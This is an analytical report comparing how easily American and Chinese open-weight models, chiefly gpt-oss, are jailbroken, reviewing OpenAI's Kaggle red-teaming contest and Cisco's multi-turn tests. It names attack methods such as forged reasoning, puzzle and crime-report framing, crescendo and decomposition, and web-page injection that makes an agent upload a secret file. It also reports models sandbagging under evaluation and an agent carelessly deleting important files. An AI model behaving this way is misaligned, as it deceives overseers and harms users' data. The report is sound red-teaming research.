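In August, OpenAI called for reports of vulnerabilities and also opened a public contest on Kaggle to find flaws in gpt-oss-20b. NBC News then sent the company its findings. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that asking its chatbots for help with mass harm violates its usage policies, and that it might ban a user who does so repeatedly. The spokesperson also said that OpenAI constantly refines its models and regularly holds events like the August call. This answer is reasonable for ChatGPT but irrelevant to gpt-oss, because OpenAI can't ban the user of a downloaded copy or update the weights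 on that person's computer.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the test as *Incident 1238*, dated October 10, 2025. The entry rests on the NBC News article alone, so it isn't independent confirmation. It also calls the prompt publicly documented, but NBC News wrote only that people have documented thousands of jailbreaks, and it withheld its own prompt. OpenAI's model card describes gpt-oss as relatively robust to known jailbreaks, which the result contradicts only if the prompt was already public.

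### Known attacks and fitted attacks

Models learn to refuse from examples, so a test built from known jailbreaks mostly covers ways of disguising harmful requests that the developer could have seen in advance. An attacker who studies the model's replies can search for a disguise that the training didn't cover, and needs to find only one.

In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how uneven the resulting protection is. They used AI agents to build working versions of 30 attacks from published papers, then ran all 30 against ten models, using the same harmful requests and the same judge, GPT-4o. When tested in the original papers' settings, their versions had a mean success rate within 0.3 percentage points of the published mean.

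The average attack success rate for gpt-oss-120b was 9.13%, the lowest of the ten models, and half the attacks never worked. But one attack, which hides the request behind a puzzle that the model must solve in steps, worked 82% of the time. Another, which presents the request as part of a crime report, worked 51%. Without these two attacks, the average would be about 5%.

The average is the expected success rate for an attacker who picks one of the 30 attacks at random. Someone who tries all 30 on each request should succeed at least 82% of the time, because the strongest attack alone achieves that. The paper describing that attack came out in February 2025, six months before gpt-oss, so even "known jailbreaks" can mean very different things depending on who draws up the list.

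Models are vulnerable to different attacks. One that never worked on gpt-oss-120b succeeded 94% of the time on GPT-5.1, a newer closed model from OpenAI. Most of the 30 attacks had been demonstrated on GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and Fang and colleagues ran them with their usual settings rather than tuning them to each model. The good average for gpt-oss may therefore be partly due to attacks that suited other models better.

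That can't be the whole explanation, because the same attacks, tested with the same requests and judge, had an average ASR of 71.4% against Qwen3-14B, a Chinese model released a few months before gpt-oss. The researchers work mainly at Chinese institutions, so a bias towards American models is unlikely. The main mismatch between the models is that gpt-oss-120b has about eight times as many parameters. This comparison is better evidence for an American advantage than anything in the model card.

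The advantage shrinks when the attack adapts. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) introduces an automated search for a made-up earlier conversation that leads a model to comply. The test used 50 harmful behaviours and two criteria for success, one strict and one lenient. The middle two columns below use the lenient one.

| Model | Average of five methods | New attack | New attack, strict criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
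| gpt-oss-120b | 31.2% | 90% | 72% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 100% | 94% |

On plain requests, one of the five methods, gpt-oss-120b never complied, while Qwen3-8B complied about a third of the time. The new attack reduced that difference to ten points under the lenient criterion and 22 under the strict one. The other two models' averages fell in between, at 39.5% for gpt-oss-20b and 45.8% for Llama 3.1 70B, but the new attack succeeded every time against both under the lenient criterion. Gpt-oss-20b is closer in size to Qwen3-8B than gpt-oss-120b is, so its better average suggests that size is not the only cause of the gap.

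Attacks that take less effort have intermediate success rates. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), GPT-4o-mini rewrote each prompt over four rounds. The attack succeeded against gpt-oss-20b on 15 of 38 HarmBench requests (39%), counting only replies with the top harmfulness rating. Cisco measured a success rate of 61% against gpt-oss-120b in multi-turn conversations, compared with 7% for single prompts.

Some attack will probably succeed against any current model. Davies, whose team has tested safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that jailbreaks have succeeded against every frontier model, although safety improvements have made them much harder to build. On that view, the useful comparison between an American and a Chinese model is how much work it takes to find a successful attack. The Chicago team's 15 hours is a rough measure of that work for gpt-oss-20b, but the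 team has no comparable figure for Qwen or DeepSeek.

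## The public red-teaming challenge for gpt-oss-20b

On the day OpenAI released the gpt-oss models, it opened a public contest to find flaws in the smaller one, gpt-oss-20b. The contest ran on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, and offered $500,000 in prizes. Entrants found weaknesses, including one that also affected OpenAI's closed models. But the contest didn't measure how often attacks succeed, so it can't show whether gpt-oss-20b is harder to misuse than a Chinese model.

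### Rules and scoring

Teams had three weeks, until August 26, and ten winners would receive $50,000 each, according to the contest page, *Red‑Teaming Challenge* by Sculley, Marks and Howard (2025). A team could submit up to five findings and one write-up explaining how it had found them. Each finding needed a file of prompts and outputs so the judges could reproduce it.

Entrants could use any method that didn't retrain the model or alter its weights, so they couldn't edit out its refusals. But they could do more than write prompts. An entrant running the model on their own computer could study its internal activity or control how it chose each word.

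The judges scored each finding from 0 to 10 on five scales: severity of harm, number of people affected, novelty, reproducibility and methodological insight. They also graded the clarity of the write-up. None of these scales measures how often an attack works. Suppose one team submits a well-known jailbreak that succeeds nine times in ten, and another submits a new one that succeeds once in fifty tries, with a script that replays the successful run exactly. The well-known jailbreak would get 0 for novelty, while the new one could score well on novelty and get at least 5 for reproducibility.

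Three of the seven judges, D. Sculley, Jason Wolfe and Wojciech Zaremba, worked at OpenAI. The others were the researcher Neel Nanda, Samuel Marks of Anthropic, Joseph Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception.

### The failures OpenAI asked for

OpenAI wanted problems that nobody had reported before, and named nine topics of interest:

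- Reward hacking: exploiting a flawed measure of success, for instance with a confident but false answer.
- Deception: knowingly stating falsehoods to reach a goal.
- Hidden motivations: pursuing a covert goal while appearing to comply.
- Sabotage: corrupting files or inserting subtle bugs.
- Inappropriate tool use: taking destructive actions in response to a harmless request.
- Data exfiltration: leaking training data or secrets.
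- Sandbagging: concealing abilities during a test.
- Evaluation awareness: behaving more safely when a test seems to be under way.
- Chain-of-thought problems: leaving things out of the visible reasoning, or disclosing harmful material in it.

None of the nine is a plain jailbreak, though the last comes close. In most of the others, the user may have asked for nothing harmful. But the contest page also mentioned potential for misuse, and the judges honoured some jailbreaks.

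The choice of topics probably influenced what entrants found, since a contest that lists deception and sabotage but not weapons or fraud will tend to attract entries about the listed topics. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, gave one AI attacker 45 versions of its instructions and ran 22,500 attacks against five open-weight models. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named a risk very broadly or very precisely than when they were in between. Success rates were also higher when the instructions gave examples of harm, and lower when they defined harm explicitly. The attacker was a language model, so the effect on human entrants could be different.

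### How many took part

Sources disagree about the size of the contest. An undated copy of the contest page, saved by a participant, lists 5,555 entrants and 207 submissions. MCML, a machine-learning research centre in Munich, gives over 5,900 participants and a field of more than 600 in *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025). Nils Durner, who received an honourable mention, reports more than 600 submissions in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*. Holistic AI (2025), an AI governance company on one of the winning teams, gives a figure of more than 600 for both research teams and submissions.

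The last two counts agree because each team filed one write-up. The figure of 207 most likely dates from before the deadline, when many teams had not yet submitted. The best estimate is therefore that about 5,900 people signed up and a little over 600 teams made a submission. Those teams would have needed nearly ten members on average to include everyone who signed up, so most entrants probably submitted nothing.

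The judges named ten winners and some honourable mentions, and entrants refer to a "Top 20". Fifteen of these teams presented their work at an online workshop in October.

### What the entries found

Charles Ye and Jasmine Cui found that gpt-oss-20b can treat text in a user's message as its own reasoning and act on it, a weakness similar to one the Chicago team had reported. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) later measured this weakness in six OpenAI models using the 313 StrongREJECT requests, each sent once, in a single message.

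| Model | Plain requests and standard jailbreaks | Forged reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini | 0–4% | over 80% |
| Three sizes of GPT-5 | 0–4% | 17–52% |

The rates for standard jailbreaks come from OpenAI's own model cards, so the two columns aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is far too large for that or repeated attempts to explain. All six models came from OpenAI, so the rates don't show whether Chinese reasoning models share the weakness to the same degree. Another top-20 entry, by Shuo Chen and his team, also examined weaknesses in safety training that relies on reasoning.

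Durner's entry showed that gpt-oss-20b follows the instruction hierarchy unreliably and can leak documents a developer has supplied as background. This fits OpenAI's finding that both gpt-oss models obeyed the hierarchy less well than o4-mini. One chart in the entry used the wrong baseline, so it showed a change in the model's refusal rate in the wrong direction. Durner reported the error after the contest in *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge*.

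The judges praised a different part of the same entry as "particularly interesting work in evaluation-aware sandbagging". Durner had found that the model's behaviour could change when it appeared to be under evaluation. If that effect is common, it matters for every test in this comparison, because jailbreak benchmarks are evaluations and their results might not carry over to ordinary use. But Durner also saw large differences between companies hosting the model and between runs, and thought it was hard to reach definite conclusions about gpt-oss, so the effect still needs to be investigated and measured.

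Several entries found that gpt-oss-20b is less safe as an agent, with tools and a task to carry out, than as a chatbot. Holistic AI and University College London won a prize for *Mind the Gap*, which also included the repeated-rewording attack described in the previous section. In one test, an attacker inserted an instruction while the main agent was handing part of its work to a second agent. This succeeded 67% of the time, but never when the team tested the model on its own. Holistic AI doesn't say how many attempts either figure is based on, and it sells products for managing such risks.

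The set-up also limits what the team's results show about gpt-oss-20b in general. The researchers ran the model at low reasoning effort, which makes it reason less before it answers, because developers often choose this setting to save computing power. They suspected that the setting could also weaken the model's defences. *Mind the Gap* reports that they drew 50 HarmBench requests at random and kept the 38 that the model refused when asked plainly. The model did not refuse the other 12 (24%), even without a jailbreak. Some of those may have been requests for copyrighted text, which are much less dangerous than HarmBench's other requests.

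An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. Another contest entry, *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025), describes a test in which gpt-oss-20b had to delete a set share of the files in a folder but spare the important ones. The model took risks with files it should have kept in about 70% of runs. The rate was 10% when the important files came first in alphabetical order and 100% in two other arrangements, with ten runs of each. The problem disappeared when the request asked for "most" of the files instead of giving a number. The same model had complied with plain harmful requests at most 3.3% of the time, so its good refusal training didn't prevent careless behavior as an agent.

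Ye and colleagues also tested agent hijacking, which is different from jailbreaking. They ran 100 attacks that hid instructions in a web page to make an agent upload a secret file. The attack without forged reasoning worked 26% of the time on gpt-oss-20b and at most 2% of the time on the other five models. Adding forged reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70% on all six.

### Examples without a failure rate

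Teams submitted the attacks that worked, and nobody counted the failed attempts or the thousands of entrants who may have tried briefly and given up. Without those counts, 600 submissions could come from a model that breaks easily or from a robust one that people put a great deal of effort into attacking.

Some entries did include success rates, but these rates depend heavily on the set-up. Lin and colleagues rebuilt the Chicago team's attack from its public description and measured a success rate of 3.3% in one comparison and 28.4% in another. The Chicago team had reached about 85%, counting several tries per request. Lin and colleagues hadn't received the original code, so their version may have been worse than the original.

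They also found a fault that could make the model look safer than it is. With randomness turned off, gpt-oss-20b got stuck repeating itself on 162 of 200 test prompts. A judge model would probably count such a reply as a failed attack, even though gpt-oss-20b hadn't properly refused. Cisco also tested DeepSeek R1 with randomness turned off, so comparing the two models at that setting could overstate how well gpt-oss-20b resists jailbreaks.

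A contest can produce usable rates if the organiser sets the tasks. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a contest with 11 fixed challenges that two security companies, HackerOne and Hack The Box, ran in September 2025. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 took part. About 98% of participants solved the introductory task, but only 34% solved the last one, which had several layers of defence. These figures are shares of people who eventually succeeded, not attack success rates, but an organiser could compare models by giving each the same challenges and time limit.

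OpenAI's contest tested only gpt-oss-20b, not gpt-oss-120b, and no Chinese model went through the same process. It produced a long public list of flaws in gpt-oss-20b, with no equivalent for Qwen or DeepSeek. That list isn't evidence that the American model is weaker, because 600 teams competing for the same prize money would probably have found many flaws in Qwen3 too.

### Criticism and the case for public contests

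Jen Weedon, who has led trust and safety work at technology companies, criticised the contest's emphasis on novelty in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals* (Weedon, 2025), two days after the contest opened. OpenAI asked for unreported vulnerabilities without making clear which ones it already knew about or whether it had fixed them. The contest also gave little attention to harms that safety teams already deal with, such as child sexual abuse material, misinformation and unhealthy attachment to chatbots. She worried that dramatic hypothetical threats were drawing attention away from harms that people already suffer.

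The focus on novelty is easier to defend than Weedon allows. Developers can test for known harms with existing benchmarks, so a public contest is most useful for finding problems that nobody has thought to include in them. A prize for known jailbreaks would mostly have paid people to copy them. But this defence only works if OpenAI deals with the known harms elsewhere, and Weedon is right that outsiders had little way to check whether it did.

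She also wanted OpenAI to explain which findings it would act on and why, and warned that red teaming without such an explanation could become "accountability theater". But she credited OpenAI for seeking outside help and letting more people take part in safety research.

Supporters put more emphasis on that last point. Victoria Westerhoff, who directs AI red teaming at Microsoft, praised OpenAI's approach, speaking to Infosecurity Magazine (2025). In a separate panel session, she said excitement about AI could bring new kinds of people into cybersecurity. Microsoft (2025) ran its own contest on agent hijacking, partly to teach people about the problem and give them somewhere safe to practise. One prizewinner, who trains language models for a living, said taking part had made him reconsider how important safety is.

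Open weights also helped outsiders find a flaw in larger models that they couldn't inspect. Ye and Cui looked inside gpt-oss-20b and showed that it represented forged reasoning much like its own. They then found the same weakness in o4-mini and GPT-5.

### What OpenAI did with the findings

Entrants published write-ups on Kaggle, and OpenAI announced the winners there. It is unclear whether OpenAI published an account of the findings or said which of them it acted on. It had been more forthcoming with the outside experts who reviewed its safety testing before the release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI told it which nine it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest (METR, 2025).

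OpenAI doesn't seem to have released a corrected gpt-oss-20b. In April 2026, its page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, showed the two original gpt-oss models and the gpt-oss-safeguard models, but no revised version. A corrected release would at least have protected people who downloaded the model later.

OpenAI worked on two of the same weaknesses in its closed models. For *IH-Challenge* (2026), it trained a version of GPT-5-Mini to follow the instruction hierarchy better, then had 127 remote workers attack both the original and the retrained model. Their success rate fell from 36.2% to 11.7%, even though they made more attempts per task on the retrained model.

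The second project dealt with forged reasoning. A model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models came up with this type of attack during training. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 resisted such attacks 5.2% of the time, compared with 95.9% for GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had trained partly on the attacking model's attacks. The test measured whether an attacker could override a developer's instructions, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.6 resists harmful requests equally well.

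Wallace and colleagues describe the discovery as independent and call Ye and colleagues' paper concurrent work. But Ye and Cui had entered the attack in OpenAI's contest about eleven months before *GPT-Red* appeared, and presented it at the contest's workshop. OpenAI may still have found it independently, since teams at a large company don't always know of each other's work. There is no clear evidence that the contest led to either improvement, and neither helps people who run gpt-oss-20b.

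## Cisco's multi-turn test of eight open-weight models

Cisco's *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) is one of the few studies to test American and Chinese open-weight models against the same multi-turn attacks. It covers four American models, three Chinese ones and one French one. The American models resisted better on average, but the two groups' results overlap a great deal, and about half of the American lead comes from one very small model that may have been too weak to give harmful help.

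### How Cisco ran the test

In the single-turn part, Cisco tested each model on 1,024 prompts drawn at random from its private database and covering 102 kinds of threat. For example, 65 prompts concerned malicious code. Each model replied once to each prompt, with no follow-up.

For the multi-turn part, Cisco used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, as the attacker. It gave the attacker 96 malicious goals, such as stealing data or spreading misinformation, and five strategies for pursuing each goal:

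- Crescendo: starting with harmless questions and escalating gradually.
- Decomposition: splitting a request into innocent-looking parts and combining the answers.
- Role-play: asking the model to take on a character.
- Misdirection: keeping the context ambiguous so that the purpose is unclear.
- Refusal reframing: presenting the request differently after the model declines.

Conversations typically ran for five to ten turns, and the attacker adapted to each reply. GPT-3.5 Turbo then judged whether the attacker had achieved its goal. A model failed if it produced harmful content, revealed confidential material such as its system prompt, or let the attacker get around a restriction. It passed if it refused or turned the request into something harmless.

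### American and Chinese averages

| Model | Country | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B (Google) | US | 15.33% | 25.86% |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | US | 6.35% | 39.66% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (Z.ai) | China | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | US | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | China | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | China | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | US | 16.70% | 87.02% |
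| Mistral Large 2 | France | 21.97% | 92.78% |

The mean multi-turn ASR was 51.7% for the American models and 71.4% for the Chinese ones. On single prompts, the means were almost the same, at 11.2% and 12.7%. The Chinese mean was 17 to 24 percentage points higher for each of the five strategies, so no single strategy accounts for the multi-turn gap.

A mean of three or four models depends heavily on which models the tester picked. If the label "Chinese" were assigned at random to three of these seven models, the labelled group would have a mean of 71.4% or higher in 7 of the 35 possible assignments, so a gap this large would appear about one time in five even if country made no difference. Without Gemma 3 1B, the American mean rises to 60.3%, and the chance of such a gap rises to about one in three.

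The individual results overlap too. Llama 3.3 did no better than Qwen3-32B, and GLM-4.5-Air did better than Phi-4, although that difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Comparing models of similar size gives contradictory results. Qwen3-32B is closest in size to gpt-oss-20b and Phi-4, and both American models resisted multi-turn attacks far better. The closest match for Llama 3.3 70B is GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model with about 106 billion parameters, which did far better than Llama. Release dates favour the Chinese models, since all three came out in 2025, while Llama 3.3 and Phi-4 date from December 2024.

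Someone choosing between these models would learn more from their individual scores than from their country of origin, since the best two were American but so was the second worst.

### Why the rates rose in conversations

Cisco's main conclusion was that multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts. In its own table, the ratio ranges from 1.7 for Gemma to 8.5 for Phi-4. The mean success rate across all eight models was 13.1% for single prompts and 64.2% for multi-turn attacks.

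Press coverage made the rise look steeper than it was. VentureBeat wrote that success rates climbed from 13% to 92%, but that compares the average rate across models on single prompts with the worst model's rate in conversations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Multi-Turn Attacks Expose Weaknesses in Open-Weight LLM Models* reported success rates above 90% "against most tested defenses", but only Mistral Large 2 passed 90%. The phrase resembles Cisco's description of a separate paper, in which other researchers attacked 12 defences.

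Cisco attributed the rise to the models' inability to keep up their defences over a long exchange. Some of the rise may just be because an attacker with five to ten turns can try more than once. If the tries were independent, a 13.1% chance of success per try would give a 50% chance of at least one success in five tries and 75% in ten. The measured mean of 64.2% lies between the two.

The same calculation for each model, using its own single-turn rate, gives these ranges:

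| Model | Expected from 5 to 10 independent tries | Measured in conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 56–81% | 26% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28–48% | 40% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 32–54% | 48% |
| Phi-4 | 28–48% | 54% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 63–86% | 80% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49–74% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60–84% | 87% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 71–92% | 93% |

This estimate is crude because the early turns of a conversation are often harmless, so they aren't real attempts, and because the two parts of the test used different requests. Attacks also tend to succeed on the same easy requests, which would make the true effect of repetition smaller. To measure how much conversation itself adds, Cisco would have had to give a single-turn attacker the same number of tries on the same 96 goals.

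Qwen3-32B exceeded its range the most, so it may have a particular weakness in conversation. Gemma 3 1B fell far below its range, which needs a different explanation.

### Did Gemma 3 1B resist, or was it too weak to help?

The low success rate of multi-turn attacks on Gemma could mean that Google trained it well to refuse. It could also mean that a model with one billion parameters loses track of a long conversation and never produces what the attacker wants. The judge would record a failed attack in either case.

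Gemma's single-turn results in Cisco's test are hard to reconcile with strong refusal training. Single prompts jailbroke Gemma more than twice as often as they did gpt-oss-20b or Phi-4. Prompts that manipulate the context of a request succeeded 33.7% of the time against Gemma, compared with 25.1% for Qwen3-32B and 5.1% for gpt-oss-20b.

A second test found Gemma 3 1B even easier to jailbreak. In *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026) sent 73 jailbreak prompts to each of six small models. They collected many of the prompts from places where people share them, such as Reddit and Discord. Gemma 3 1B failed on 49 of the 73 (67%), the worst result of the six. Another 20 timed out, so it resisted only 4 of the 53 it finished answering.

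Jaiswal and colleagues also tested ten models on 94 prompts designed to override a model's instructions. Gemma 3 1B failed on 62.8% of them, while Gemma 3 4B failed on none. Cisco's result for the 1B model may therefore be a poor guide to the rest of the Gemma 3 family.

The small Chinese models did better than Gemma on the jailbreak prompts. Qwen3 1.7B failed on 8 of 73 and a small version of DeepSeek R1 on one, while Llama 3.2 3B failed on 36. But Qwen3 1.7B had the worst result on the override prompts, at 71.3%, so the Chinese models weren't consistently better.

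The February study has serious weaknesses of its own. A language model judged the responses, and people checked only a subset of its verdicts. The jailbreak results show no successful attacks on Qwen3 4B, but it also completed none of the 73 prompts. Several models often returned nothing, which Jaiswal and colleagues counted as resistance and attributed to an internal safety mechanism. A software fault seems at least as likely. Jaiswal and colleagues also recorded no failures for Mistral 7B on the override prompts, although Tseng and colleagues had found that model highly susceptible to jailbreaks.

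These faults make the study's zeros unreliable, because an empty reply or a timeout can hide a weakness. They don't explain Gemma's 49 failures, since neither fault can produce an answer that a judge marks as harmful.

The results suggest that Gemma 3 1B often agrees to harmful requests, and that its low multi-turn rate is partly due to limited ability. The evidence isn't conclusive because neither study graded how useful the answers were. Tseng and colleagues had found that an older two-billion-parameter Gemma gave answers about as specific as larger models did, but they used single prompts. A direct test would be to give Gemma 3 1B harmless tasks spread over ten turns and measure how often it completes them.

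Until someone does this, the American mean without Gemma, 60.3%, is the safer figure to use. It leaves a gap of 11 points between the American and Chinese models.

### Cisco's explanation and an alternative

Cisco links the results to each lab's priorities. It says Meta and Alibaba concentrated on capability and left safety measures to the companies that use their models, while Google and OpenAI gave more weight to safety. As evidence, Cisco cites Meta's statement that developers are "in the driver seat" in tailoring safety.

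Cisco bases this explanation on the gap between the single-turn and multi-turn rates, which it calls the security gap. Gemma has the smallest gap, at 10.5 points, and Cisco takes this as a sign of careful alignment. But a small gap can also come from a poor single-turn score. A model that failed 90% of the time in both parts of the test would have no gap.

Cisco's later work also weakens the case. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 closed models from five American companies. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the largest increase, from 18.10% on single prompts to 73.35% in conversations. If Google's priorities explained why Gemma 3 1B held up in conversations, the company's far more capable flagship should have held up too. Cisco nonetheless wrote that narrower gaps were more common among labs that publicly emphasise safety.

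A simpler pattern fits the 2025 results better, though not perfectly. Models tended to resist attacks better if their developers had discussed safety. Cisco noted that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't discuss safety or security in their technical reports. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft described steps against malicious fine-tuning, and Z.ai published results on safety benchmarks. The mean multi-turn attack success rate was 86.2% for the three companies that didn't discuss safety and 51.0% for the five that did. That 35-point gap is considerably wider than the gap between American and Chinese models.

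This grouping puts Z.ai with the American developers and Mistral with the other two Chinese ones, which fits their results. Llama 3.3 is the obvious exception. With only eight models, though, many groupings could produce a large gap. A company may also have done safety training without mentioning it in its technical report. DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3-32B both withstood more than 80% of the single prompts, which a model without any refusal training would be unlikely to do.

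### How far to trust the numbers

Cisco used GPT-3.5 Turbo as both the attacker and the judge. It argued that using one model for both roles made the assessment objective, but a model that judges consistently can still make systematic errors. Cisco reported no comparison with human graders, and it warned in a disclaimer that the results may include false positives and false negatives. As the example from Chouldechova and colleagues showed, a judge that errs differently on two equally safe models can create a 14-point gap between them, which is larger than the 11-point gap between the American and Chinese models when Gemma is excluded.

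Using GPT-3.5 Turbo as the attacker probably made the models look safer than they are. Much more capable models were available in late 2025, and one of them might have found weaknesses that GPT-3.5 Turbo missed. Since the tested models have different weaknesses, a better attacker could also have changed their ranking.

Cisco's description of its sample size, 499 conversations "across all models", is ambiguous. Read literally, it means about 62 conversations per model, which would make the 95% margin of error on gpt-oss-20b's 39.66% about 12 points either way. If Cisco held 499 conversations with each model, the margin would be about 4 points.

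The larger number, 499, is more plausible. Qwen3-32B's published rate of 86.18% is impossible with 62 conversations, since 53 successful attacks would give 85.5% and 54 would give 87.1%. It requires at least 123 conversations. Pursuing 96 goals with five strategies each would also take 480 conversations, which is close to 499. However, none of the eight published rates matches a whole number of successes in 499 conversations, so Cisco may have discarded some conversations or counted them in another way.

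Even with 499 conversations per model, chance could produce a difference of about 6 points between two models. The difference between GLM-4.5-Air and Phi-4 is just under that. The much larger difference between gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-32B would be too large to attribute to chance on either reading of the conversation count.

Cisco sells AI Defense, a product that protects companies against these attacks, and it used part of that product to run the test. It therefore has a commercial reason to publish high success rates and to recommend extra protection, which it did. Selling the product gives it no obvious reason to favour one country, and the results weren't flattering to Meta. So Cisco's commercial interest is a better reason to doubt how high the rates are than to doubt how the models rank.

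A high rate also doesn't necessarily mean a model is dangerous. Cisco's public leaderboard uses 96 categories for multi-turn attacks, the same as the number of goals in the 2025 study. The categories include biological weapons and ransomware, but also plagiarism, vulgar language and pirated songs. If the 2025 goals were similar, helping a student cheat would have counted the same as helping build a weapon.

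### gpt-oss in two sizes

In 2026, Cisco tested both gpt-oss models and the gpt-oss-safeguard models, which OpenAI derived from them to classify content. It ran all four without added filters or system prompts.

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 7.24% | 61.22% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 14.17% | 79.59% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 12.33% | 78.57% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 17.55% | 91.84% |

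The larger model was more resistant in both pairs and under both kinds of attack. All four multi-turn rates correspond to whole numbers out of 98, so Cisco probably counted 98 conversations per model. With that many conversations, the 18-point gap between the two standard models is larger than chance would usually produce.

Cisco concluded that size affected resistance more than the safeguard training did. This is true of the single-turn rates, but only by a small margin. In conversations, the two effects were about equally large, and the safeguard training made the models less resistant. OpenAI advises against using the safeguard models for chat, but Cisco tested them in chat because anyone who downloads the weights can use them that way. Further training for another purpose seems to have weakened the refusals, both here and when DeepSeek retrained Llama for reasoning.

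The effect of size within gpt-oss doesn't hold in other families. Conley and Chang found the reverse among OpenAI's closed models, where GPT-5.4 had a multi-turn ASR of 24.68% and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano had about 12%. The Huawei researchers also found that larger Llama models were less safe than smaller ones. Testers comparing gpt-oss with a Chinese model should therefore say which size they used, but they can't correct for a size difference by assuming that larger models are safer.

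### The same model at 40% and at 80%

gpt-oss-20b appears in both of Cisco's tests of open-weight models. Its multi-turn ASR was 39.66% in November 2025 and 79.59% in 2026, and its single-turn ASR also more than doubled. OpenAI hadn't released a new version in between, so the change must have come from the way Cisco ran the test. At 40 points, it is twice the gap between the American and Chinese means.

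Cisco's post on the 2026 test refers to the earlier study but doesn't mention the discrepancy. Its published methods show several differences between the tests, including the one of closed models:

| | Eight open-weight models, 2025 | gpt-oss models, 2026 | Fifteen closed models, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompts per model | 1,024 | Not stated | 2,006 |
| Multi-turn sample per model | Probably up to 499 conversations | Probably 98 conversations | About 466 attacks in 97 conversations |
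| Strategies | Five | Not listed | The same five, plus a rarely used sixth |
| Attacker and judge | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Not named | Not named |

A harder set of prompts could explain part of the increase. In 2025, Cisco drew its single prompts at random and suggested weighting future tests toward the techniques that had worked best. By May 2026, according to Conley and Chang, it was choosing prompts partly for their high success rates. If Cisco had already made this change when it tested gpt-oss, the rates would have risen without any change in the model.

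The way Cisco counted successes may explain another part. In the closed-model test, each conversation contained about five attacks, and Cisco counted every attack separately. The gpt-oss test had almost the same number of conversations per model. If Cisco counted a whole conversation as a success whenever one of its attacks worked, the rate would be much higher for the same replies. This is only a guess, and it can't explain why the single-turn rate also doubled.

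In the one test that included both models, attacks on gpt-oss-20b succeeded half as often as attacks on DeepSeek V3.1. Combining the two tests would be misleading because gpt-oss-20b's 2026 rate (79.59%) is almost identical to DeepSeek V3.1's 2025 rate (79.65%), which would make the American model look no more resistant.

### The closed models and the reasoning setting

The 15 closed models had a mean multi-turn rate of 27.5%, less than half the 64.2% for the eight open-weight models. Their rates ranged from 7.89%, for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, to 88.30%, for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning turned off. Anthropic's five Claude models were between 11% and 17%.

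The closed models were newer and Cisco had changed its method, so the comparison doesn't show that keeping the weights private makes a model more resistant. The ranges for open and closed models also overlap almost completely, and Gemini 3 Pro and Grok did worse than gpt-oss-20b, GLM-4.5-Air and Phi-4 had done in 2025. Cisco concluded that open and closed models share a weakness in long conversations.

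Single prompts were sometimes the stronger attack. All three Amazon Nova models failed less often in conversations than on single prompts, with Nova Lite's ASR falling from about 64% to 29%. Gemma 3 1B also did surprisingly well in conversations after a poor single-turn result, but Conley and Chang don't establish why the Nova models did.

Turning on reasoning cut Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn ASR from 88.30% to 43.47% in otherwise identical tests. This is the most useful finding for comparing countries because all three Chinese models in the 2025 study can also run with or without reasoning, and Cisco didn't report which mode it used. gpt-oss-20b always reasons before it answers. If Cisco ran the Chinese models without reasoning, that could account for much of their higher mean ASR. If it ran them with reasoning, their ASR might be even higher without it.

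One model from one company isn't enough to show that reasoning generally has this effect, and in the gpt-oss contest, forged reasoning gave attackers a new way to jailbreak the model. But a single setting changed Grok's result by more than twice the difference between the two countries' means, so a test that doesn't account for that setting can't show that a 20-point difference is due to the developers' nationality.

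### Cisco's leaderboard

Cisco also publishes a leaderboard that could support a better comparison. Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley explain that Cisco tests each model without adding guardrails and gives equal weight to its resistance to single-prompt and multi-turn attacks. In August 2026, the list included Llama, Gemma, Phi, Nemotron and gpt-oss from the United States, and DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, GLM and MiniMax from China. It had the 4B, 12B and 27B versions of Gemma 3 but not the 1B version, so a comparison based on it would avoid the most doubtful result of the 2025 study.

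The leaderboard seems to share its data with the closed-model report. Shvartsman, in *Cisco Built an LLM Security Leaderboard*, gives GPT-5.4 a multi-turn score of 75.3 out of 100, which matches 100 minus the 24.68% ASR that Conley and Chang reported two months later. The leaderboard's scores are therefore probably safer to compare with that report than with "Death by a Thousand Prompts".

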